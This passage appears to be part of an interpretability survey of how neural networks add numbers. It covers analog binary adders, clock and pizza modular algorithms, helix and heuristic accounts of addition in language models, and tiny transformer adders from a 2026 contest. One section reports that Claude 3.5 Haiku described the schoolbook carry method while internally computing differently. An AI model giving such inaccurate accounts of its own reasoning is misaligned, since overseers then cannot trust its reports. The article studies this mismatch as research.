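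Huang and Li also found this difference in trained networks. They trained networks on sums of 2 to 19 terms and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough data, the sine networks stayed nearly perfect far beyond their training lengths, while the ReLU networks fell to chance. A small transformer also needed fewer examples with a sine activation than with ReLU.

None of this means that ordinary activation functions rule out Primozic's method. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gives a ReLU network with hand-set weights that uses the same idea. It first adds up the lowest bits of both numbers, as far as the bit it wants to compute, and calls the result s. It then builds steps from pairs of ReLU units:

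step at t = ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t)

A step at t is 0 when s is below t and 1 when s is t or more. Bit j of the answer must switch on at 2ʲ, off at 2 × 2ʲ and on again at 3 × 2ʲ, so three steps are enough. The whole adder needs one hidden layer with eight units per bit, or 64 units for 8-bit numbers, compared with 12 in Primozic's first layer. We cannot tell from Primozic's experiment whether ordinary training would find such weights or learn to use carries instead. Networks with ordinary activation functions have learned periodic representations of numbers in other addition tasks.

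The activation function does not always lead to an analog solution. In a later project, *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs*, Primozic used Ameo in small recurrent networks, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A network that had to repeat the pattern −1, −1, 1 learned to store two bits and update them with two logic gates. Another, which had to tell whether a string of brackets was balanced so far, stored the number of open brackets as one continuous value that went up or down by 0.04 with each bracket. The adder's small number of layers may also have favoured the analog method, since the network did not have eight layers to pass a carry through.

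### What 32,385 combinations cover

Primozic checked the network's accuracy on 32,385 input combinations and described these as all the possible ones. But there are 65,536 ordered pairs of 8-bit numbers, or 32,896 if order is ignored.

32,385 equals 255 × 254 / 2, the number of ways to choose two different numbers from 255 values when order does not matter. A test of that size would leave out one of the 256 values, every sum of a number with itself, and the reverse of every remaining pair. Primozic does not explain the figure, so the program may also have tested more pairs than the post suggests.

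Reversed pairs would also be worth testing, because the network might not give the same answer when the two numbers are swapped. Some of its weights differ slightly between the two numbers, and others have opposite signs. If the missing value was 255, the test also missed 11111111 + 00000001, the sum that Primozic had worried about. Zhechev and Walas found six or seven errors in their 8-bit adders, and a network with that many could easily get a perfect score on a test of fewer than half the pairs.

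### Why the method does not scale

A unit that computes the top bit directly from a + b must separate 511 possible sums, from 0 to 510. Each extra bit doubles the number of sums, but the range of totals over which Ameo works as a wave stays the same, so neighbouring sums move closer together.

Even in Primozic's network, some sums come very close to a zero crossing. The unit for bit 5 must separate sums of 63 from sums of 64. With exact doubling weights, its totals for 63 and 64 would be on opposite sides of zero, each about 0.03 away. With the trained weights, 63 + 0 gives about 0.007 and 4 + 60 gives about −0.003. Both have the correct sign, but a slightly larger error in the weights would have flipped one of the signs.

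Two 32-bit operands have about 8.6 billion possible sums. Neural networks often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. That is enough for operands of up to 23 bits, but not 32. If the first operand is 4,294,967,295, which is 32 ones in binary, and the second is 0, this format rounds the sum up to 4,294,967,296. The lowest 32 bits of that number are all zeros, so every bit of the answer would be wrong. Units for the lower bits could avoid the problem by ignoring the higher inputs, but the top bits depend on the whole sum. More precise number formats raise the limit but don't remove it.

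A ripple-carry adder doesn't have this limit, because it stores only one carry bit at a time, however long the numbers are. Primozic's network has a fixed 16 inputs, so a longer version would need new weights as well as finer precision. Adding eight bits at a time and passing the overflow, which is always a single carry bit, to the next block would keep the totals small.

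## Addition by rotation in small networks and language models

The networks in this section add modular or decimal numbers instead of binary ones. They are relevant because they are among the most closely studied learned adders and their tasks are related to binary addition. Primozic's 8-bit adder did modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus (256 in that case). Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 is 1.

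Unlike the binary adders, these networks usually receive each number as a single symbol, so they have no digits to line up and no columns to carry between. Before training, a network's random weights contain no information that 36 is even or that it comes just after 35.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all its training sums right but failed on most of the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late generalization grokking.

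The trained network had arranged the numbers around circles, so that each number a had an angle:

angle of a = 360° × k × a / 113

The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, two identities from school trigonometry give the angle of the sum:

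cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives each possible answer c, with angle C, a score:

score of c = cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is highest, at 1, when C points in the same direction as A + B.

The same procedure can add 8 and 6 modulo 12 on a clock. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. The 8 is at 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The 6 is at 180°, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The number at 60° is 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

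With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours 1 and 3, which both score 0.87. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. The table shows this for 8 + 6 with frequencies 1, 3 and 4.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
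| 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.50 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.37 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 9 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.37 |
| 10 | −0.50 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. Only the answer 2 scores high on all three frequencies, and its lead grows from 0.13 to 2.

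Nanda and colleagues' network, which added modulo 113, used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

### Testing the explanation by intervention

Nanda and colleagues changed parts of the network and measured the effect on its loss, to test whether the network relies on its periodic weights or whether they are only a by-product of training. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been acting as noise.

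They also found that 433 of the 512 units in the layer after attention closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. The procedure requires ten quantities from this layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers removed only those ten, the network did worse than random guessing.

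These tests are much stronger evidence than a resemblance between weights and waves. They show that the ten quantities are necessary and that little else is. They provide less evidence about how the units multiply cosines and sines, which no single unit does directly.

The team also tracked how the procedure developed during training. The network first memorized its training sums, over about 1,400 passes. The rotation procedure then grew gradually until about pass 9,400, but test accuracy stayed low because the memorized answers interfered. Accuracy jumped only after weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, had removed the memorized part. Someone watching only test accuracy would have thought the procedure emerged thousands of passes later than it did.

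The method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on modular addition with pictures also learned to combine periodic features through trigonometric identities.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock and argued that similar networks often learn a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention that always mixed the two numbers equally.

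The network with constant attention also put the numbers on circles, but it seemed to average the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 8 + 6 and 11 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 12. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

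The network needs something like an absolute value to treat the two ends of a line alike, and ReLU units can easily supply it. The clock requires multiplying one input by the other. Zhong and colleagues think attention makes this possible, which would explain why a network without working attention averages the inputs instead.

Unlike the clock, the pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the slices meet. On a clock face, the pairs 8 and 2 and 9 and 3 both have their midpoint there, although their sums are 10 and 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network got 33% of sums right. With three circles, it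 got 91% right and the clock network got them all right.

They then used a formula for each procedure to try to predict the scores for every possible answer. The formulas differ only in that the pizza's score shrinks as the inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. For each of the pizza network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

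A further experiment varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. As attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza procedure to the clock procedure, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some networks appeared to use both procedures, on different circles.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer transformers that got every held-out sum right, only 34% passed the paper's strict test for circular arrangements. With two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The rest had arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' procedures for later study.

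### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, such as 12 = 3 × 4. The remainders modulo the factors then determine the remainder modulo their product. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we can add them modulo 3, which gives 2, and modulo 4, which also gives 2. The numbers below 12 that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11. Those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12.

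The table above shows the same calculation. Frequency 4 gives its top score only to 2, 5, 8 and 11, which all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Frequency 3 gives its top score only to 2, 6 and 10, which all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. A set of numbers with the same remainder is called a coset. Only 2 belongs to both cosets, so it has the highest total when the scores are added.

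But 59 and 113 are prime, so they have no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosen the idea of a coset. A wave that goes around 11 times over 66 numbers has exactly the same value at numbers 6 apart, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. If the wave goes around 11 times over 67 numbers instead, a step of 6 makes 66/67 of a turn, so 0, 6 and 12 get nearly the same value, and the difference grows with each further step. The numbers that get a high value form an approximate coset.

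The team trained transformers and plain networks with one to four layers on prime and composite moduli. Nearly every unit in the first layer received a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. In many settings, the team could replace units in every layer with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy.

They also predicted how many frequencies a network needs. According to their theorem, four random frequencies are enough modulo 113 for at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by a tenth of the number of frequencies. For a modulus of a million, 12 are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. (The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable list of numbers for each symbol, which learns about half as many frequencies as there are numbers.)

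The method follows the theorem less closely than its name implies. In exact remainder arithmetic, each factor rules out most answers, but no single factor is enough to identify the right one. With a prime modulus, any one frequency ranks the right answer first, and adding more frequencies only widens its lead. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use exact cosets where they could. At a modulus of 66, the networks did prefer frequencies that divide it, but they often learned only one of these along with several that do not. The evidence best supports the view that the networks share a way of combining waves, of which exact remainder arithmetic is a special case.

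### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues accept that clocks and pizzas differ in detail. They compare them to a standard method for searching a network of links, which remains the same algorithm even when two programmers write it with different data structures. In that sense, their paper and Zhong and colleagues' can both be right.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up largely by the same team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and looked at the shape formed by each group's inputs over all pairs of numbers. Both networks gave the same flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the team concluded that the clock is possible in theory but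 does not arise naturally in practice.

This seriously challenges the original distinction, but some of the evidence for it still holds. Zhong and colleagues found their differences mainly in the final scores, while the disc is in the first layer of units, and two networks can start from the same shape and process it differently. The comparison also showed a small but statistically significant difference between the two kinds of transformer. A plain network that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut-like surface instead of a disc. The team counts this as the same class of solution because flattening the surface in a certain way gives the disc.

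So the answer depends on how much detail a description includes:

| Level of description | Do the networks match? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, if all of them are correct |
| Overall strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues: waves of several frequencies single out the answer |
| Combining the two numbers | Disputed: Zhong and colleagues found two methods, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found one |
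| Individual weights and chosen frequencies | No, these vary from run to run |

Binary adders raise the same question. A hardware designer who cares about delay would treat ripple-carry and lookahead adders as different algorithms, though one could also call them the same. The third row of the table is the most useful for predicting mistakes. A damaged or undertrained pizza network should fail on nearly opposite numbers, while a clock network should not. The broader description fits both networks, so it does not predict this difference.

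### Numbers on a helix

A language model learns addition as a small part of predicting text, so it could have learned a much messier method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In all three models, each number from 0 to 99 is a single input symbol.

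The models' internal values for a number a closely followed nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this arrangement a generalized helix. The table shows what each circle would contribute to 36 + 59.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
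| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight-line part can then separate 95 from 195. No step involves a carry. Neighbouring numbers on the period-100 circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error there could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles help prevent this. On the period-2 circle, for example, odd and even numbers are on opposite sides.

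To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum whose first number had been changed. They then replaced the model's internal values for that number with the helix values for the original number, a technique called patching. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original sum's answer by 86% as much as patching in the model's actual internal values did. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by 37% as much.

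They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position in the text. Units in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the units were enough to complete 80% of the sums. When the researchers replaced these units' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

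Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock. They showed that the two angles go in and the angle of the sum comes out, but they could not find the step that combines them, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in their small network either. The helix for the sum accounted for less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'. The clock may be one of several methods that run in parallel.

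### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied many of the same models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In their view, the models use a large collection of simple rules rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table of answers.

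When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68 = 158, one unit responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other units respond when an operand is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each unit adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

The team used patching to find which parts of the model matter. When they replaced everything else with its average value, the right answer kept 96% of its normal score, measured relative to the top-scoring answer. Within the parts that matter, about 200 units per layer were enough, or 1.5% of the total. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these units to at least one rule, counting a match when the inputs that activated the unit overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule called for. Neither the 96% nor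 the 91% means that the rules explain over 90% of the model's answers.

Switching off units gave more direct evidence. When the team switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. In Pythia, switching off 25 units per layer that matched a particular sum brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

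The rules also partly explain Llama's mistakes. Sums that Llama got wrong had slightly more matching units than sums it got right, but those units together gave somewhat less support to the right answer. For example, a unit for even numbers might respond to most even numbers but miss 226, a gap that an exact algorithm would not have.

The disagreement with Kantamneni and Tegmark is smaller than the titles suggest, because the bag of heuristics describes individual units and the helix describes what many of them do together. A unit that responds when the answer ends in 5, for example, can be described as a rule of thumb or as part of a period-10 wave. The descriptions differ in how orderly they take the units to be as a whole. If the units formed perfect waves, the fitted waves should have preserved all of GPT-J's performance, but they preserved about three quarters of it. The units are also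 unlikely to be unrelated rules, because nine quantities could stand in for a number so well.

Both studies also depend on the model reading a whole number as one symbol. Models that read one digit at a time, including the addition-only transformers discussed next, have to combine the digits in some other way.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds even when the question doesn't look like a sum. One such question is which month is six months after August. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model got 82% of questions about months right, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

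To find the month six months after August, Llama seems to convert August to 8, calculate 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 to February. It represents the months in a circle but doesn't seem to rotate six places around it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the work, explains the addition step. The model adds separately on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, getting 0, 4 and 4 for this sum. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the first two results fix the last digit as 4, but the model needs circles with larger periods to determine the rest of the number.

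The evidence again comes from patching. Feucht and colleagues first found the small part of the model's internal state that held the result, around layer 18 of 32. When they copied this part from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a question about months into an ordinary sum produced the predicted number in just over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The team suggests that the model does not represent the hundreds when it works with months, since such sums are always small.

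The model often failed on questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" When the researchers patched the result from such failed questions into an ordinary sum, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but then failed to convert the total into the right month, which here is June.

Twenty-eight units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, appear to do the adding for all four kinds of question. They fall into groups, one for each period. This is consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' much larger count, which covers every unit that affects the answer across 16 layers.

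Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size to change the model's answer by moving the result along them. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control what later layers do, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The study is still a useful warning against inferring a procedure from a representation, because the model contains a circle of months with just the right shape for the task but doesn't use it in the calculation.

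### A model's description of its own method

In a 2025 study, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers followed features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable properties, from the question to the answer. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9.

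The last digit and the estimate together determine the answer, because only one number in any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5 and the estimate only has to pick the right ten. The last-digit path resembles the period-10 circle in the other models, and the estimate partly does what the larger circle and the straight line do. This trace covers only one sum, so it doesn't give a share of the model's behaviour to compare with the percentages above.

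When the model was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its output described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing the 5, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers had seen it use a different method. Both methods give 95, so checking the answer could not reveal the difference.

The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, but it learned to add by getting better at predicting the right number. Its training did not require the explanation to match the calculation. The model need not have been hiding anything, since it may have had no usable record of its method to report.

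One sum in one model doesn't show that such descriptions are always wrong. An explanation given after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. If the model writes out the carry before the answer, it can use the carry from its own text, so the written steps may become part of the calculation. In both cases the description is another output that researchers have to check against the model's internal computation. Llama's failed month questions are the reverse case, in which the internal addition was right but the output was wrong.

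## Transformers that add: hand-written and trained weights

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information between positions, and then a small network of hidden units processes each position separately. The fixed number of layers makes long carries difficult. If each layer moved a carry one column, a two-layer transformer could move it only two columns, however long the numbers were.

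Transformers can get round this by writing the answer one digit at a time. They run all their layers again for each new symbol and can read the symbols they have already written. If the lowest digit comes first, each run only has to handle one more column, and it can work out the incoming carry from the previous column's digits. A column with operand digits x and y and answer digit z passed on a carry exactly when x + y is greater than z. For example, 7 + 2 gives the answer digit 9 without an incoming carry and 0 with one, and only the second case produces a carry. A single layer could therefore add this way, provided its attention finds the right digits. If the highest digit comes first, as in ordinary writing, the transformer has to work out the effect of all the lower columns before writing anything.

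### Numbers longer than those in training

In early experiments on binary arithmetic, Delétang and colleagues (*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, 2022) trained several architectures on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 500. Only a recurrent network with a tape-like memory learned an addition rule that worked at the longer lengths. Transformers and LSTMs did little better than guessing each bit, and no architecture generalized to longer inputs in multiplication.

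Later researchers made it easier for transformers to find matching digits, mostly in decimal addition. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists two of the best-known results. In the first, "Abacus" embeddings gave each digit a position code based on its place within its own number. A transformer using them, trained on 20-digit sums, got 97.9% of 100-digit sums right. In the second, a transformer received index hints, which are extra symbols that label digits of the same place value. After training on 40-digit sums, it got 99% of 100-digit sums right with one position encoding, but accuracy fell to zero with others.

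These methods reached 2.5 to 5 times the training length. The hybrid in *Rational Transductors* (2026), which combines a transformer with a learned finite-state machine, went much further. It trained on 10 to 40 digits and added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A standard transformer in the same experiment scored 0% at 100 digits, but it was a weak baseline because it learned a separate code for each position, and the codes for positions beyond the training lengths were never trained. The paper attributes the hybrid's success to learning the exact adder. A perfect score at 1,000 digits would support this only if the test included long carry chains, which random sums seldom contain.

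### The AdderBoard contest

In AdderBoard, a public contest that began in February 2026, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit decimal numbers. Papailiopoulos, who maintains it, started by giving the same task to two AI coding agents. Claude Code trained a transformer with 6,080 parameters, and Codex trained one with 1,644. Other entrants soon produced much smaller ones.

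An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must contain attention and generate its answer one symbol at a time, using code that would work equally well for another task. The program around the network may not pair up digits or track carries. Entrants may choose the input format, including the order of the digits, as long as it doesn't encode the answer.

The contest ranks trained and hand-coded entries separately. A general learning method must find the weights in a trained entry, while the designer sets them directly in a hand-coded one. AI systems helped build many entries in both classes.

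Record parameter counts have fallen quickly. In April 2026, the leaderboard listed 62 parameters as the trained record, although *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already described a trained adder with 57. The hand-coded record was 10. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that an AI agent had designed a 5-parameter adder in eight minutes for $1.05. The table also includes a hand-written design that Litzenberger explains in detail in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*.

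| Adder | How the weights arose | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first entry | Training | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's first entry | Training | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Leading trained entry, April 2026 | Training | 62 | 100% |
| MicroAdder | Training | 57 | 100% |
| Litzenberger's entry | Design | 36 | 100% |
| Leading hand-coded entry, April 2026 | Design | 10 | 100% |
| Ganesan's agent, October 2026 | Design | 5 | 100% |

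The parameter counts depend heavily on the counting rules. A number that the network uses in several places counts once, and a fixed position encoding doesn't count at all, even though it helps align the digits. If each operand has ten digits and a separator follows the first operand, matching digits are 11 positions apart, so a fixed wave that repeats every 11 positions gives them the same code. The 5-parameter adder and several earlier entries use such a wave.

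The parameter count of Litzenberger's design depends on the counting rule: it is 95 if every non-zero number counts and 36 if simple copying is free. Litzenberger's code page, *TinyAdder*, also has a 9-parameter version, which Litzenberger admits is pushing the rules. Ganesan's agents moved four of the five weights into constants in the program code, which cut the official count to one without making the adder any simpler. *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest run by the investment firm Paradigm, with a stricter rule that also counts frozen parameters and most stored tables.

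### Litzenberger's running total

Litzenberger's adder has two layers and outputs the highest digit first. It multiplies each digit by its place value, adds up the results, and gets the digits of the answer from the total. It never pairs up the digits of the two numbers.

The place values come from an attention head with a fixed penalty for distance, a scheme called ALiBi. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so a penalty of log 10 per position makes a weight ten times smaller with each step. The head attends to the symbol before a number, and its weight on that symbol shrinks tenfold from each digit to the next, as place values do. The plus and equals signs restart the sequence for the second number and the answer.

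The second layer has to add up the digits multiplied by their place values, but an attention head computes averages. A head that attends equally to N positions gets the sum divided by N. The network cannot easily multiply by N, so Litzenberger also divides by N the values that the network compares with the total. Digits already written in the answer count as negative, so the total is always the amount left to write.

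The network then picks the digit d for which (d + 0.5) × place value is closest to what is left. In a two-digit version, 27 + 15 leaves 42 to write. For the hundreds digit, the candidates are 50, 150 and so on, and 50 is closest, so the digit is 0. For the tens digit, 45 is closest, so the digit is 4, which leaves 2. For the ones digit, 2 is exactly halfway between the candidates 1.5 and 2.5, so the design needs a small correction that rounds the digit up to 2.

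No step computes a carry. As in Primozic's 8-bit adder, the carry is implicit in the size of a single quantity, and both methods are limited by numerical precision. The total needs about 11 decimal digits of precision, but 32-bit floating-point numbers offer only about seven, so Litzenberger used 64-bit numbers. Those offer 15 or 16, which limits the length of the operands.

Litzenberger doubted that a transformer could feasibly learn these weights. The output scores are so large that they would probably make training unstable, and almost nobody trains in 64-bit precision.

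### How MicroAdder adds

MicroAdder has one layer, one attention head and two hidden units. It writes the lowest digit first. Each symbol starts as five numbers, two for the digit and three for its position.

The attention head's weights depend only on position. Digits with the same place value have the same position code in both operands, so the head gives them equal weight. The network outputs each digit at the position of the previous one, so the head also has to attend one column ahead. A learned rotation of about 28° between each position's query and key makes this possible. Without it, the scores would be symmetric, and the column ahead would get the same score as the column behind.

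MicroAdder places the ten digits on an arc of a circle, about 7.7° apart. When the head averages two digits, it gets the midpoint between them. Pairs with the same sum, such as 0 + 9 and 4 + 5, have midpoints in the same direction from the centre of the circle, as in the "pizza" networks. MicroAdder avoids those networks' trouble with nearly opposite numbers because its arc covers only 69°.

An open arc doesn't wrap around, however, so sums of 4 and 14 have different midpoints, although both leave a 4 in the column. The network has to detect when a sum reaches 10. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page about MicroAdder's immediate predecessor, shows that model's two hidden units doing this together. Zarechnev found that a single hidden unit wasn't enough.

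It is less clear how the 57-parameter network detects a carry from the column below. When the lowest digit is written first, a carry can be found by comparing the previous answer digit with the operands. Zarechnev argues in the introduction that a one-layer transformer cannot pass carries through its earlier outputs and must look ahead at the input digits instead, but later in the same paper says that the 57-parameter network does pass carries through its output. The later claim fits the network's perfect score on a test that includes the longest possible carry chains, although a good enough lookahead could also achieve that score.

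If the later account is right, MicroAdder is close to a ripple-carry adder that uses its own answer as memory, while Litzenberger's adder is an analog calculation. MicroAdder needs less precision because it only has to distinguish 19 column sums and whether there is a carry. Litzenberger's adder becomes more vulnerable to rounding errors as the numbers get longer, whereas a single wrong carry in MicroAdder could make all the digits that follow wrong.

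### Training on more carries

Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev added sums with many carries to the training data. These started at 30% of the examples, and the program phased them out once the network got more than 90% of digits right. The network learned to add with about one random seed in ten. Raising the share under this rule led to a cycle: accuracy rose, the program removed these sums, accuracy fell, and the program put them back.

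Zarechnev then raised the share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. All three seeds succeeded, which Zarechnev describes as an improvement from about 10% of seeds to 100%.

The improvement is probably real, since a method that works for one seed in ten would succeed three times in a row only once in a thousand attempts. But a method that works for half of all seeds would succeed three times in a row one time in eight, so three runs can't establish a rate of 100%. The comparison also changed the share of carries, the schedule and the network all at once, with the network going from 75 parameters to 74. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev gives one seed that works and no success rate.

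Extra carries also helped the Neural GPU, but only on numbers no longer than those it was trained on. MicroAdder's results don't show whether it has the same limit, because it was trained and tested only on numbers of at most ten digits. Its position code goes once around a circle in ten steps, so an eleventh operand digit would have the same angle as the first.

### Different procedures for different digits

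Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 5-digit decimal sums. They found that the model, which had to write the highest digit first, handled each digit of the answer almost separately.

For a middle digit, three attention heads process three neighbouring columns. One head computes the sum of the digit's own column without the carry, which has ten possible values. Another computes whether the next lower column adds up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. A third computes whether the column below that adds up to 10 or more. This makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the hidden units store the right digit for each, though they did not confirm this by experiment.

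The first two possibilities for the next lower column are the decimal versions of the "generate" and "propagate" signals in a carry-lookahead adder. For each digit, however, the transformer uses only the two columns below. It can add 45 + 55, where the carry from the ones column passes through one column that sums to 9. In 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two such columns to reach the thousands. Neither of them produces a carry by itself, so the transformer writes 0 instead of 1 as the thousands digit. Quirke and Barez predicted this kind of failure from their analysis and confirmed that the transformer performed badly on such sums, even though they had added extra examples to its training data.

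The evidence for the division of labour is good. Disabling the head that adds the digit's own column raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, and disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Disabling all the heads at one step usually made only one digit of the answer wrong.

The claim that the network uses distinct algorithms is less well supported. It computes the last two digits with a shorter version of the procedure it uses for the middle digits, which is expected because they have fewer columns below them. It does seem to treat the first two digits differently. It learned them faster and used all three heads in another way for them, but Quirke and Barez did not work out how.

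Larger models may take similar shortcuts. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models predict carries by looking only one digit ahead, which works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more than two.

### The gap between the two classes

Zarechnev compared MicroAdder's 57 parameters with a 40-parameter hand-written adder and took the ratio, 1.43, as a measure of the extra parameters needed when the solution isn't known in advance. The ratio is 5.7 against the hand-coded record of April 2026 and more than 11 against the 5-parameter design. It grew because designers found smaller solutions and made better use of what the rules don't count, not because learning the solution became harder.

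All these numbers are upper limits on the smallest possible size, since a working adder doesn't prove that a smaller one is impossible. It proves only that its architecture can represent 10-digit addition and, if it was trained, that training can find suitable weights. The trained record fell from 6,080 to 57 between February and March 2026, mainly because people and AI agents found better architectures and training data. Much of the original gap therefore existed because nobody had tried these yet.

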